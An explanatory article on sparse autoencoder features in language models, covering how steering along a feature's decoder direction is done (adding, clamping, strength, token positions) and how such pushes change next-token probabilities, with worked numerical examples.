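# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features, and what the boosted tokens show

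## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why push on one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes as it uses its input text to predict the next word. The SAE rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of a few vectors from a large, fixed dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. Many features are active mainly on text about something a person can name, such as neuroscience, tunnels and ferries, or mistakes in computer code.

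Each feature has its own vector, and steering means adding that vector to the model's activations while it runs to see how the output changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) pushed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet so hard that the model described itself as the bridge. Most pushes have less dramatic effects, and a common shortcut is to list the words or word pieces that a push makes more likely and infer the feature's meaning from them. Judging how reliable that inference is requires some background, starting with how a language model predicts the next word from text.

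### From text to next-token probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token in the text. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention blocks add information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP blocks add the result of a computation on that position alone. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at the last layer, together with whatever the layers in between have added in response.

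Information moves only forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar" the residual stream cannot yet differ between the two sentences, because the words that settle the meaning come later. (Anyone who looks through example texts for a feature should keep this in mind: the words after a token cannot have caused the activation at that token.)

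After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. A token gets a high logit when the residual stream vector points in much the same direction as the token's column. The model also rescales the vector just before this step, but we can ignore that for a first intuition, as the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, does in its explanation.

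The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The train went over the", and the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "hill", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "soup". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If we then add 1 to the logit of "bridge", its probability rises to 47%, and "hill" falls to 47% although its logit hasn't changed. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a push that makes some tokens more likely always makes others less likely.

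### How an SAE takes a vector apart

A residual stream vector has thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely means anything to a human. SAEs are based on the idea that the meaningful units are directions in the space, that a model uses far more of these directions than the space has dimensions, and that only a few are active at any token. If this is right, it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a dictionary of vectors such that any activation can be rebuilt from just a handful of them.

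An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the residual stream vector *x* and computes one number for each feature, the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector out of the activations:

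x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, and *b* is a bias, a fixed vector that the SAE adds for every input. M is large. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, the SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have about 64,000 features for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. Only 50 or 100 of them can be active at a token.

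Training has to enforce that scarcity, because an SAE with a dictionary this large could otherwise rebuild every vector by making many features slightly active. In a two-dimensional toy example, the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector to rebuild is (2, 2.5). The first two directions reproduce it exactly, with activations of 2 and 2.5. The direction (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activation of 3.2, gives (1.92, 2.56), which misses by a squared distance of 0.01. If the training loss is the squared distance plus 0.1 for every active feature, the loss is 0.2 for the exact answer and 0.11 for the approximate one. Training therefore favors the approximate answer, because using one fewer feature lowers the loss by more than the small error raises it.

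SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Templeton and colleagues penalised the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, penalised the number of active features and gave each feature a threshold below which its activation counts as zero. The Qwen SAEs keep only the largest 50 or 100 activations.

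The sum leaves out the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which is not small. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues used fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports more recent measurements of public SAEs, including two at layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features each. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 features active per token, and the other left 19% unexplained with about 76.

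Errors in the residual stream also seem to do more damage than their size suggests. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, next-token prediction got worse by more for residual stream SAEs than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though the SAEs left roughly the same share of the activations unexplained. They guess that this is because the residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, so an error there affects everything downstream. When steering, we can avoid this problem by computing the error and adding it back after the edit, so that only the push changes the activations.

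Here, "feature" means an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. Most of the literature also uses the word for the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to keep "feature" for those concepts and call a dictionary entry a "latent". Whether a given entry matches a concept in the model has to be checked, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete.

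### Why the push uses the decoder direction

So every feature has two directions, kᵢ in the encoder and dᵢ in the decoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) start training with the two equal and then let them move apart. A natural way to detect a vector is to check how far the input points along it, so it may seem odd that kᵢ and dᵢ need to differ.

Dictionary directions overlap, so a feature can seem present when it isn't. For example, suppose a dictionary has just two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (2, 0), which contains only the first. The dot product of the input with (0.6, 0.8) is 1.2, which falsely signals the second feature. An encoder direction of (0, 1.25) avoids this because it is perpendicular to (1, 0). It gives 0 on the input and still gives exactly 1 on (0.6, 0.8). A good encoder direction therefore depends partly on which other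 features it must not respond to, and Jørgensen and Hansen give this as the reason for not treating encoder directions as clean representations of a feature.

Steering uses the decoder direction rather than the encoder direction, and the formula for x̂ shows why. If the activation fᵢ rises by one unit and the other activations stay fixed, the reconstruction changes by exactly dᵢ. So adding dᵢ to the residual stream corresponds to adding more of the feature, at least according to the SAE's reconstruction. Adding the encoder direction (0, 1.25) from the toy case would instead insert a vector that never appears when the feature is present. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) calls the encoder direction a key and the decoder direction a value. The key determines which inputs activate the feature, and the value is what the feature contributes to the stream.

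### The public collections

Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the collection that McDougall and colleagues describe, puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments on it. Current work therefore relies on a few open collections. These include the Gemma and Qwen releases and one for Meta's Llama, which He, Shu and colleagues trained and describe in *Llama Scope* (2024). In the model names below, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

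| Collection | Models | Coverage | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B, selected layers of 27B | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B-Base | All layers | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All layers, in base and instruction-tuned versions | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | All layers, residual stream only | *Qwen-Scope* |

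Each SAE belongs to one layer of one model, and feature numbers in one SAE don't correspond to those in another. The model's version also matters. Six of the seven Qwen models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on the grounds that those are closer to what people use.

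### What a label records

Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually label each one by running the model over a large body of text, collecting the passages where the feature's activation is highest, and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. Tens of thousands of features are too many to describe by hand, so researchers give the passages to another language model and ask it for a short description, called a top-context label.

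A top-context label describes the inputs that activate a feature. It comes from the encoder's side of the SAE, and the decoder direction, which acts on the rest of the model, plays no role in choosing the passages. In an earlier and much smaller model, for example, Anthropic's researchers had found features that predict biology nouns after the word "the" in a text about biology. Such a feature activates most strongly on "the", but the tokens it promotes are the nouns. The label "the word 'the' in biology texts" would be accurate but would leave out this effect. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that descriptions of this kind often miss what a feature does to the text a model generates, which limits their use for steering.

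Some features have no top contexts to label. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, which has 34 million features, about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Each of these still has a decoder direction, and one could push along it.

### Two tests for an interpretation

Templeton and colleagues judge a proposed interpretation of a feature by two criteria, specificity and influence on behaviour. Specificity means that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. Influence on behaviour means that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

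Templeton and colleagues tested specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a text matched a feature's interpretation on a scale from 0 to 3. They did this for roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features. The match was good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The four features are a favourable sample, since the researchers picked them for their straightforward interpretations. The test also checks only that the concept is present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

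Pushing on a feature tests whether it influences the model's behaviour, which specificity alone cannot show. One of the researchers' features was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. This is good evidence that the feature is active on errors in code, but, as the researchers pointed out, it is no evidence that the feature has any corresponding effect. So they set its activation to three times its observed maximum while the model processed code without a bug, and the model produced an error message. When they set the activation to minus five times the maximum on code that did contain a bug, the model printed the result that correct code would have given.

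Steering gives stronger evidence than any number of example texts, because the researchers caused the change in behaviour. It also has practical uses. *Qwen-Scope* reports that when a model mixed Chinese into an English answer, suppressing a single Chinese-language feature removed the mixing. But someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is "relevant", usually already knowing the feature's label, and reading transcripts one at a time is too slow for dictionaries with tens of thousands of features.

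A ranked list of promoted tokens could help with both difficulties, since it gives every token a number and a computer can produce one for every feature. The label leaves out the feature's effects, but the list alone may not establish them, because a token can rise for different reasons. It can rise because the decoder direction favours it directly, because later layers reacted to the push, or perhaps because the push was big enough to upset the model whatever its direction.

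## How is a steering intervention carried out?

Steering changes one intermediate result inside the model without changing the weights. The researcher picks a layer and a feature from the SAE for that layer, then attaches a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever the layer produces its output. The hook edits the residual stream vector at each token position, and the rest of the model runs as usual on the edited vectors to produce the logits. During text generation, the hook runs once for the whole prompt and then once for each new token.

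The choice of layer depends partly on which SAEs exist, but researchers tend to steer between the middle of the model and its last quarter. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) uses layers about four-fifths of the way through Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

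One can find a feature by searching the labels or by comparing activations on two sets of texts. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared activations to find features for making models less toxic. They ran an SAE on 300 highly toxic prompts and 300 harmless ones, and kept the ten features whose average activation was highest on the toxic prompts relative to the harmless ones. They added up the ten decoder directions and scaled the sum to length one to get a single steering direction.

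### Adding and clamping

The simplest edit adds a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction. If x is the residual stream vector and u is the decoder direction scaled to length one, the edited vector is

x′ = x + c·u

The coefficient c sets the strength of the steering, and a negative c reverses its direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) use this method in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. The hook makes the same change at every position where it acts, regardless of the text.

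Clamping instead sets the feature's activation to a chosen value v. To see what this does to the vector, write x as the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus the reconstruction error e. Moving the activation from fᵢ to v changes the reconstruction by (v − fᵢ)dᵢ. If we leave the error in place, the edited vector is

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

So clamping also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose that dᵢ has length one and that c and v are both 10. Where the feature is inactive, both methods add 10. Where its activation is already 4, clamping adds only 6, while adding still adds 10 and brings the total to 14. (Running the SAE again on the edited vector may not return exactly v. Other features may also appear to change, because their encoder directions overlap with dᵢ.)

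The difference between clamping and adding is larger when the goal is to suppress a feature. Clamping the feature to zero removes its contribution where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere. Adding a negative multiple of its direction changes the model's activations at every position, so where the feature is inactive, the model receives the reverse of the feature. No SAE activation corresponds to that, since activations cannot be negative. Clamping to a negative value has the same problem. Templeton and colleagues did this when they set their code-error feature to minus five times its maximum.

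*Scaling Monosemanticity* set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation. Five times the maximum was enough for some other features. At that level, a transit infrastructure feature made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. An addition feature made the model claim that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explain that the function computes a sum.

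At such strengths, clamping and adding differ little. The bridge feature was inactive on the prompts, so clamping started from zero and added the full amount. Even if the feature becomes active by itself once the model writes about the bridge, its natural activation should rarely exceed the observed maximum. Clamping to ten times the maximum therefore adds between nine and ten times the maximum, compared with exactly ten for adding. With a target of twice the maximum, the natural activation could supply up to half of the target, so the choice of method matters much more.

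Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a third rule. They raise the feature's activation by s times f_max, the largest activation of any feature on the prompt:

fᵢ′ = fᵢ + s·f_max

This is a form of adding, with a step size that depends on the prompt. Unlike the formulas above, Arad and colleagues' method passes the edited activations through the decoder and replaces x with the output.

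### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

When the decoder's output replaces the residual stream vector, the reconstruction error disappears. The edited vector is then

x′ = x̂ + s·f_max·dᵢ = x − e + s·f_max·dᵢ

At s = 0, this still replaces the model's activation x with the approximation x̂, so its predictions change even without steering.

The toy SAE from the previous section shows how leaving out the reconstruction error can mislead. It rebuilt the vector (2, 2.5) as (1.92, 2.56), so the error is (0.08, −0.06). Suppose we push by 0.1 along the feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), intending to change the vector by (0.06, 0.08). If we don't add the error back, the vector actually changes by (−0.02, 0.14), so the first coordinate moves the wrong way. With a push of 1, the intended change is (0.6, 0.8) and the actual change is (0.52, 0.86), which is proportionally much closer.

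In real SAEs, dropping the error can change the vector by an amount of the same order as the pushes that researchers use for steering. The two Gemma 2 2B SAEs mentioned earlier left 19% and 23% of the variance unexplained. The square roots of these fractions show that the typical error is 0.44 to 0.48 times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

If we compare a steered run that drops the SAE's reconstruction error with the ordinary model, the list of boosted tokens will mix those that rise because of the feature with those that rise because the error is missing. One remedy is to pass the unsteered run's activations through the SAE as well, with s = 0, so that both runs lack the error. The comparison then isolates the effect of steering, but in a slightly damaged model whose later layers may respond differently. The other remedy is to keep the error,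 as the formulas for adding and clamping above do. A strength of zero then returns x exactly, so the ordinary model is the right baseline.

The choice of baseline, whether the ordinary model or a plain reconstruction, matters more for weak pushes and for rankings of the whole vocabulary by how far each token moved. It hardly affects the score used by Arad and colleagues, which is based partly on the probability of a feature's expected tokens after a large push (s = 10) on a neutral prompt. Their definition subtracts the ordinary model's value, but they note that on such a prompt the steered run alone is enough. A token with almost no probability in the ordinary model probably has almost none after a plain reconstruction either, so subtracting either baseline gives nearly the same score.

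### Measuring the strength of the push

With a direction of length one, the coefficient c is a distance in the residual stream. The same distance can be enormous in one model and negligible in another, because the vectors themselves differ in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the mean norm (length) of the residual stream vector in three instruction-tuned models and chose their coefficients accordingly:

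| Model | Layer | Mean norm | Coefficients tried | Largest push / mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1577 | −1000 to 1000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 772 | −400 to 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 35 | −10 to 10 | 0.29 |

The effect of a steering coefficient depends on its size relative to the residual stream vector, because later layers rescale that vector before they use it. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of the vector's mean norm in Llama but only 0.6% of it in Qwen. Qwen therefore needs much larger coefficients, such as 1000, which is about 60% of its mean norm but would be almost 29 times the mean norm in Llama.

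Two numbers describe that relative size. The norm ratio is the length of the edited vector divided by the length of the original, and the cosine is that of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. Both can be calculated with Pythagoras' theorem if the push is at right angles to the original vector, which is roughly true of most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A push of 1000 on a vector of norm 1577 then gives a length of √(1577² + 1000²) ≈ 1867, with a norm ratio of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.84. The same push on a vector of norm 840 gives a length of about 1306, with a norm ratio of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.64.

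Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a norm ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64 in Qwen with a coefficient of −1000. These values fit a vector norm of 840 far better than the mean of 1577 in the table. The researchers attribute the difference to the generated tokens, whose vectors have a mean norm of about 840. But they also state that they averaged the ratio over the prompt positions, and if so, the generated tokens can't explain the difference.

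A few very long vectors in the prompt could produce the same gap. For example, nine vectors of norm 840 and one of norm 8210 have a mean norm of 1577. A push of 1000 gives a norm ratio of 1.55 for each of the nine and 1.01 for the long one. The average ratio is therefore 1.50, while the ratio calculated from the mean norm is 1.18. This explanation is plausible because the first token of a prompt often has a far longer vector than the others. Anyone who gives a strength as a fraction of the norm should therefore specify which positions the norm comes from, and a median would be safer than a mean.

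Templeton and colleagues gave their strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum activation. This unit doesn't depend on the SAE's arbitrary scaling. Doubling every activation and halving every decoder direction changes neither the SAE's output nor a push of three times the maximum. But the maximum depends on the texts in the sample, and the unit doesn't measure the push's length relative to the vector it changes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times the maximum still gave sentences that made sense. In the Eiffel Tower experiment described below, which used a much smaller model, anything above about four times the maximum almost always gave gibberish. One possible reason is that the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is already about a third of the typical vector norm at its layer, so ten times the maximum would be a push about three times as long as the vector.

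Arad and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple, s, of the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, which adapts it to the scale of each SAE. The best value of s still differs between features, so they had to search for it separately for each one, over a range from 0.2 to 20. Among the examples they list from layers 18 and 19, the best value was 6 for a feature about activism, 4 for one about profiles and 1.6 for one about crime.

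Instead of fixing the size of the push, one can fix the size of its effect. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p is the model's next-token distribution without steering and q is the distribution with it, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(token) · ln(q(token) / p(token))

In the earlier example with "hill", "bridge" and "soup", raising the logit of "bridge" by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12. To compare two features, we would increase the strength of each until the divergence reached the same target value, and then look at which tokens had become more or less likely. This takes several runs per feature, and the strength needed will vary with the prompt. Features with little effect on the output need a very large strength to reach the target, and may reach it by disrupting the model.

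When a model is steered with several features at once, the strength of the intervention depends on the length of the summed directions as well as on the coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three unit directions and multiplied the sum by one coefficient. If the directions were at right angles, the sum would have length √3, or about 1.73. In their Qwen experiment it had length 1.91, because two pairs of the directions partly overlapped. A coefficient of −500 on the sum was therefore a push of about 955, close to a coefficient of −1000 on a single feature. Eshraghi and colleagues scale the sum back to length one, so that the coefficient alone sets the strength.

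### Which positions to steer, and for how long

A hook can act on the prompt, the generated tokens, or both. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer at every position, including the template tokens that mark chat turns. Steering only the prompt still affects the answer, because the generated tokens attend to the edited positions.

The choice of which token positions to steer also affects a list of boosted tokens, which may come from a single prediction after the last token of the prompt. Steering at that last position directly changes the residual stream that produces the logits, while steering at an earlier position can affect the prediction only through attention in later layers. Two researchers could therefore get different lists from the same feature, coefficient and prompt if one steers only the last position and the other steers all of them.

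For longer texts, the main difficulty is that a constant push keeps acting after it has done its work. Xie found that constant steering could make a model repeat one word, as in "Since Since Since", and proposed a strength that decays as the text gets longer:

αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second, 22 for the third and about 1 for the eighth. The idea is that a push towards step-by-step reasoning only has to start the reasoning, after which the model can continue without help. Other goals need a constant strength. Xie used one to make Gemma 2 9B write only in lower case, and about 91% of the answers complied with one feature and about 92% with another, compared with 80% for a written instruction.

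After adding the push, Xie typically rescales the edited vector to its original length, which keeps the norm ratio at 1 and changes what the coefficient means. If the original vector has norm 840 and a push of 1000 is added at right angles to it, rescaling leaves about 643 units along the feature's direction and cuts the original vector's contribution from 840 to about 540. The part along the feature can never exceed 840, however large the coefficient, and a stronger push mainly removes more of the original vector.

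Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether every token needs a push at all. At each position they flip a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability p, and steer only on heads:

x′ₜ = xₜ + mₜ·α·u, where mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

They first chose α for steering at every token and then kept it fixed while lowering p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens preserved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Pushing neutral text towards fear or sadness required steering more tokens, and p = 0.7 preserved over 75% of the full effect. They report text quality for the toxicity task on Gemma 2 2B, where repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model) both rose as they steered more tokens.

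Full steering may already have brought toxicity close to its minimum, in which case a weaker intervention would look almost as good, so the 95% figure doesn't show that half of the pushes had no effect. The best strength also tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, which suggests that frequency and strength can partly substitute for each other. Describing an intervention therefore requires both the coefficient and the share of tokens steered.

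Eshraghi and colleagues also tried a variant in which one coin flip per text decides whether to steer only the first 32 or 64 positions or none at all. For fear on Llama at p = 0.5, flipping for each token gave about twice the gain of the 32-position variant. This is weak evidence against steering early tokens, because at p = 0.5 the variant leaves half of the texts unsteered. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that when both methods steer the same number of tokens, which one does better depends on the task.

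### The Eiffel Tower experiment

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to Claude 3 Sonnet steered with the bridge feature, and took it offline after 24 hours. A later attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model used an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The text that activated this feature most strongly was clearly about the Eiffel Tower, and the feature's highest activation in the data was 4.77.

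Finding a strength that worked was hard because the right coefficient depended on the prompt. On the question "Who are you?", adding the decoder direction with a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and a coefficient of 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect on the model, and 11 made it clearly mention the tower.

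A sweep over 50 prompts showed the same pattern on average. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction, and fluency. Weak pushes changed almost nothing. As the push approached about half the typical norm at that layer, the model began to mention the tower, but the grades for instruction following and fluency fell abruptly. Even stronger pushes eliminated the mentions too and produced strings such as "E E E E". The useful range was narrow, and the best coefficient was about twice the feature's maximum activation. The typical norm grew roughly in proportion to the layer number, so a coefficient that works at layer 15 would be a weaker push relative to the norm at layer 23.

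On 400 prompts, the best coefficient gave average grades of 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Each answer's overall score was the harmonic mean of its three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero and at least 1 otherwise. The overall score averaged 0.44, so at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three grades. Telling the unsteered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer gave an average of 1.67.

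With the same target value, clamping made the model mention the tower more often than adding did, without worsening fluency or instruction-following. Clamping may work better because it avoids overshooting. Once the model has written about the tower, the feature becomes active by itself, and adding puts the full steering value on top of that activation. Another proposed explanation is that clamping counteracts "suppressor" features that oppose the steering, but this fits less well with the formula for clamping an SAE activation. The activation can't fall below zero, so clamping it to a positive value never adds more than adding the same value would. Clamping could offset a suppressor only if it acted on the vector's component along the feature direction, which can be negative.

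AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, found instead that adding worked better than clamping on Gemma models. The two comparisons used different models, SAEs and concepts, so they don't show which difference explains the opposite results.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, and penalising tokens that had already appeared also reduced repetition and improved fluency. But the penalty changes the logits directly, so part of the improvement comes from correcting the output after steering rather than from better steering.

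Adding more features helped little. A search through the available layers found 19 features clearly about the Eiffel Tower. The experiment combined up to eight of them, from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and used an automated search to look for the best coefficients. Steering with two or eight features gave slightly more fluent answers than steering with one, but slightly fewer mentions of the tower. The features may be largely redundant, since some of those at layers 15 and 19 share contexts that activate them most strongly. The automated search may also have missed the best combination, because the grades were noisy and each added feature brings another coefficient to tune.

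## How does a push along one direction change the next-token probabilities?

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream to the end of the model. Let x be the final residual stream vector at a steered position in the ordinary run. With a push of strength c along the unit-length decoder direction u, the final vector becomes

x′ = x + c·u + r(c)

where r(c) is the change that the push causes in the output of the later layers. The term c·u produces the direct effect of steering, and r(c) produces the indirect effect. The direct effect on the ranking of tokens follows from the weights alone, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model on any text. The indirect effect depends on the text and on the size of the push.

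### The direct effect

Suppose the hook sits at the last layer, so that no later layer can respond and r(c) is zero. The model still normalises the final vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Most current models use RMSNorm for this. They divide the vector by its root mean square, s = ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the vector's length and n its number of coordinates, and then multiply each coordinate by a weight learned in training. Those weights are the same for every text, so we can absorb them into the unembedding matrix. If wₜ is the resulting column for token t, the token's logit is

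zₜ = (wₜ · x) / s

If we hold s fixed, adding c·u to x changes the logit by

Δzₜ = c · (wₜ · u) / s

So a token's logit changes by the strength times the dot product of the steering direction u with the token's column, divided by the normalisation scale s. In the earlier example, "The train went over the", suppose s is 2 and u has a dot product of 0.5 with the column for "bridge" and 0 with the columns for "hill" and "soup". A push of strength 4 then raises the logit of "bridge" by 1 and its probability from 24% to 47%.

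c and s are the same for every token, so they don't affect the order of the gains. Sorting the vocabulary by wₜ · u gives a projected table, a list of the tokens that the decoder direction favours according to the weights alone. Researchers first used the same multiplication, which they call the logit lens, to inspect a model's intermediate activations.

Holding s fixed causes little error when the push is small. For example, if x has length 10, a push of 1 at right angles to it increases the length to 10.05, so s grows by half a percent.

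### From logits to odds

The softmax takes exponentials, so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits:

P(A)/P(B) = exp(z_A − z_B)

A push multiplies the odds of token A relative to token B by exp(c · (w_A − w_B) · u / s), so each added unit of strength multiplies them by the same factor. If a feature's activation triples these odds, five times the activation multiplies them by 3⁵ = 243, and a fifth of the activation multiplies them by only 3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25. This may be part of the reason weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones.

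The exponential rule covers only the direct effect, so it fits features in the final layers best. A feature in an earlier layer probably acts mostly by changing what later layers do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for concepts instead of tokens, in which the log odds change in proportion to the steering strength. The derivation assumes that the model represents each concept as a direction.

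Under this rule, the odds between two tokens move in one direction only as the push grows. A single token's probability can rise and then fall, because the token competes with the whole vocabulary. Suppose each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of "soup", 1 to that of "bridge" and nothing to that of "hill":

| Strength | "hill" | "bridge" | "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
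| 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

The logit of "bridge" keeps rising as the strength increases, but its probability peaks at a strength of 1. A token's probability rises only while its logit grows faster than the average across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average increases with strength because the tokens whose logits grow fastest take a larger share of the probability. Once the average exceeds a token's own growth rate, that token's probability falls.

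Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this rise and fall for an idealised model with no normalisation and no later layers. They also found it in real language models, for most of the tokens they plotted. Each of their steering vectors was the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, such as texts with an "evil" character and other texts. They did not test SAE features, although the softmax arithmetic is the same for any direction.

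### What the final normalisation does to a large push

With a larger push, we can no longer treat s as fixed. Normalisation brings the sum of the final vector and the push back to a standard length, so a larger push shrinks the component along the original vector. The table shows this for a final vector of length 10 and a push at right angles to it. It gives the normalised vector's components along the original vector and the push as fractions of its length, so their squares add up to one. The last column gives the component along the push if s stayed fixed.

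| Strength | Along the push | Along the original vector | Along the push if s stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5 |

The fixed-scale formula is nearly right at a strength of 2 and far off at 20, so the odds grow exponentially only while the push is weak. Suppose the prompt makes tokens A and B equally likely, and a push makes A three times as likely as B. Under the formula, a push five times as strong would make A 243 times as likely (3^5). If the original push has a strength of 0.2, the actual ratio is about 237. It is only about 53 if the original strength is 2, and below 5 if it is 10.

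As the push grows, normalisation also shrinks the original vector's contribution, which reduces all the logit differences that came from the prompt. A projected table can't show this effect. Suppose the push has size 10 and its direction has a dot product of zero with every token's column. In the train example, this push multiplies the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 0.71. "Hill" falls from 67% to 58%, while "bridge" rises from 24% to 28% and "soup" from 9% to 14%, even though the direction promotes neither of them.

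This mechanism occurs in some models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that write mostly into directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, and that influence the output through the final normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later disabled the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This changed how widely the model spread its probability but had little effect on which tokens it predicted. Both papers study single neurons in older models, so they don't show how common SAE features of this kind are. If a feature behaves this way, the tokens at the top of its projected table will be mostly noise.

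As the strength grows without limit, the original vector's contribution to the normalised sum vanishes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then converge to the normalised steering direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix. In this limit the prompt no longer matters, and the tokens rank in the same order as in the projected table. The indirect effect doesn't prevent this, because every later layer normalises its input first, so its output stays bounded while c·u keeps growing. The logits stay bounded too, so the distribution converges and need not collapse onto one token, whereas in the idealised model it generally would.

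If a researcher pushes hard enough along a feature's direction, the steered model's preferred tokens will match the projected table, whatever the feature does at normal strengths. The architecture causes this match, so it can't confirm an interpretation of the feature.

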